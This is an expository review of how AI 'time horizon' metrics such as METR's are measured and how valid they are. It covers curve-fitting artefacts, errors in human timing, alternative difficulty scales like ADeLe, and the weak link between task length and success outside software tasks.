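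Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was about 12 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### How much a single horizon can show

Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicted its average success in that range but not which tasks it would complete.

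The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), calculated that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the slope shallower. The shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few very long tasks to correct it.

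Errors in the human times can also affect a model's measured horizon. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The recorded times of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry considers the correction very uncertain.

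The rate of improvement depends less on such errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could also change the doubling time.

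The choice of tasks can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Jonas Moss reanalysed the enlarged set in *METR's Data Can't Distinguish Between Trajectories* and found that four trend models fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

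### A flexible curve in place of a straight line

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, using METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Their simpler statistical model replaces log₂(t) in the formula with f(log₂(t)), a flexible curve that can bend but can't go down and is the same for all the AI models. If each doubling did add the same difficulty, as METR assumes, the curve would be roughly straight.

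Their second statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty. Human time predicts part of that difficulty, and the rest comes from features shared by similar tasks or specific to the task. The statistical model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts by one AI model at one task to agree. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeated attempts therefore supply less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

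The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people several times as long is hardly any harder for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's plot. Two models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes would differ only slightly in their chance of success on tasks of any length.

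Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy than a version of METR's formula that uses the same slope for every AI model and that had itself predicted better than the original. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so we can learn little about recent progress from the flat region.

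The cause of the flat region is unclear. Barry points out that METR's tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length, so the results at a given length depend heavily on which kinds of task are common there. If the two-minute tasks included unusually awkward ones and the 30-minute tasks were unusually tidy, the curve would flatten even if extra length made every kind of task harder. Researchers could check this by writing short and long versions of the same kind of task.

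### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian use the term "capability anchoring" for any method that expresses an AI model's ability on an outside scale such as human time. They propose five questions about whether such a method measures what researchers want:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the score is supposed to be about?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI model's ability enough to describe the results?
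3. Does the outside scale have the same objective meaning for every task, is that meaning the one researchers want, and have they measured it well?
4. Does the outside scale predict which tasks are hard for AI models? (They call this predictiveness.)
5. Does an equal step on the outside scale mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere? (They call this comparability.)

They test predictiveness and comparability, and assume the answers to the other three questions are yes. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole but poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal steps in human time don't mean the same thing across the whole range.

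Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), acknowledges that all of METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the work was scored as a whole rather than by a program. The meaning of human time is also debatable, because METR's professionals had little background knowledge of each project. A "two-hour task" is therefore closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could.

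METR responded to some of these limits in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An hour of such work may therefore be harder for a model than an hour of programming.

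### Ability without the minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model also estimates each AI model's ability, α, in units unrelated to minutes. When they shifted and stretched these abilities to fit METR's scale as closely as possible, they nearly reproduced METR's original plot (R² = 0.996). The rescaled abilities matched that plot visibly better than the time horizons from the same statistical model did.

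In METR's formula with a shared slope, the logarithm of the time horizon is the ability α divided by a constant, so plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale is the same as plotting abilities. With the flexible curve, converting an ability into minutes also requires inverting the curve, which changes the horizons in the flat region. The abilities hardly change, because they depend on results across all the tasks and the curve is close to straight outside that region.

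The trend on METR's plot therefore seems to be a trend in ability on these tasks, and it would look almost the same without minutes on the axis. The match isn't completely independent evidence, since human times helped to estimate the task difficulties used to calculate the abilities. Nguyen and Fithian also chose the shift and stretch that gave the best fit, so the R² measures only how similar the shapes are.

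Removing the minutes doesn't settle how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. Equal steps in α mean equal changes in the log odds of success on METR's tasks. A better-fitting curve can't show whether equal steps also mean equal improvements in software engineering.

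### Where length predicts little

Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to nine other benchmarks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). They decided that a horizon would be meaningless if most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

The length of a video, and so the time a person needs to watch it, only weakly predicted whether models answered questions about it correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the trend continued, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Kwa and Cheng suspected that much of each long video was irrelevant to the question, so they tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that records how much footage each answer depends on.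 Its success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The length of a video isn't the same as the time a person needs for the task, since a person can skip through the video. Kwa and Cheng accept that measured human times might predict success better. They think the relationship with video length is weak because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. Price was also a poor substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount a client had paid was not significantly related to whether o1 could do the job.

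On other benchmarks, the strength of the relationship depended on the model. The time people need to answer a science question in GPQA Diamond predicted success fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few remaining errors may come from faulty questions or other causes unrelated to how long a question takes people.

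*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. In the study, 41 language models attempted more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations, with five models attempting each example. Workers experienced in the job estimated how long each task takes a person and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

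The models met this standard 60% of the time. They were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed on a task that took ten times as long. In roughly half of the occupational groups, task length had no statistically significant effect. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

Converting METR's average slope to the same units shows how different the two results are.

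| | METR's software tasks | Mertens and colleagues' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in log odds when a task takes ten times as long | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Success rate on tasks ten times as long, starting from 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Increase in length that lowers success from 60% to 50% | 1.6 times | 32 times |

Mertens and colleagues found a slope about a third of Kwa and Cheng's minimum. A horizon on such a flat curve would depend almost entirely on the chosen success rate. The fitted curve reaches 60% success at about 3 hours and would reach 50% only at about 100 hours.

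But the flat curve doesn't prove that length hardly matters in most jobs, because the workers estimated durations without timing anyone, and random errors in the estimates would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks for which GPT-4 had predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which probably removed many of the hardest. Timing people on a sample of the tasks would show how much of the difference from METR's results comes from poor estimates.

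### Failures on items that people find easy

A human difficulty scale may predict the general trend in a model's scores without identifying items the model can be trusted to get right. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. They graded the items by measures related to human difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum. The models did worse on harder items but also made mistakes on easy ones, and there was no level of difficulty below which users could rely on them completely.

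Those models are now old, but Barry saw a milder version of the same problem in METR's more recent results, where models occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. A 50% horizon is a poor measure of such failures. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Difficulty from models' results, and scales with several demands

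Researchers can avoid mismatches with human difficulty by estimating each item's difficulty from models' own results. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this, then uses known human times to convert the estimates into minutes. The aim is to predict how long people would need on a new benchmark without timing anyone. Good predictions would save money, but a human time derived from models' results can't also be evidence that human time predicts those results. The predicted times are also likely to be misleading for work where human time and models' results are only weakly related.

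Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, also led the development of ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which describes an item with several numbers instead of one. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for the demands an item might make, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, and had a language model rate each item on every scale. A history question and a mathematics problem that both take a person ten minutes would get very different ratings.

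Comparing a model's successes and failures with these ratings gives a profile of its abilities. A program can then use an item's ratings to predict whether a particular model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Predictions based on the ratings were better than those made directly from the items' text, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were new to the program. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to estimate the risk of an error before a model answers.

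People designed the scales, and the ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need, so they may not match what is difficult for a language model. A model may reach the answer in a different way, or fail because of something no scale covers, such as how it splits words into chunks. Successful prediction on new benchmarks partly answers this objection, because scales unrelated to the models' difficulties would not predict their errors. Items with high ratings for reasoning may also tend to be long or unusual, but ADeLe has separate scales for how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, which makes such confounds easier to check.

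### A yardstick or an explanation

An external scale can be useful without explaining anything, but it has to predict success on the kind of task that matters to the user, and its units should mean roughly the same thing throughout the range. Human time meets these conditions fairly well for METR's software tasks longer than 30 minutes, as far as the measurements are reliable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes METR's clear trend as a sign that the measure captures something real. It adds that human time can't explain every improvement in AI, since some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and vice versa.

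A difficulty scale can explain why a task is hard for a model only if it measures something that affects the model. The time a person needs doesn't itself cause a model to fail, but it is related to failure when something about the task, such as a long series of steps that depend on each other, both slows people down and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A report that takes a person four hours to type, by contrast, might be no harder for a model than a short one.

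METR's definition of a task excludes some work that is merely long. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel. The occupational tasks may include more work that takes people a long time without requiring a long chain of dependent steps, which could be another reason why length had so little effect on them.

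Computational measures of difficulty are easier to connect to a cause, because a designer can directly change the number of steps or the size of the search. They explain a model's failures only if the model has to do similar work, as o1-preview seemed to do on logic grid puzzles. Puzzle size alone does not always reflect that work, and it did not in river crossing puzzles.

Researchers could test whether dependent steps explain model failures better than human time does by writing two sets of tasks that take people equally long. Tasks in one set would take long because each step depends on the last, and tasks in the other because they involve a lot of separate, routine work. If models failed much more often on the first set, dependent steps would be the better explanation. If they did equally badly on both, human time would reflect something that a count of dependent steps leaves out.
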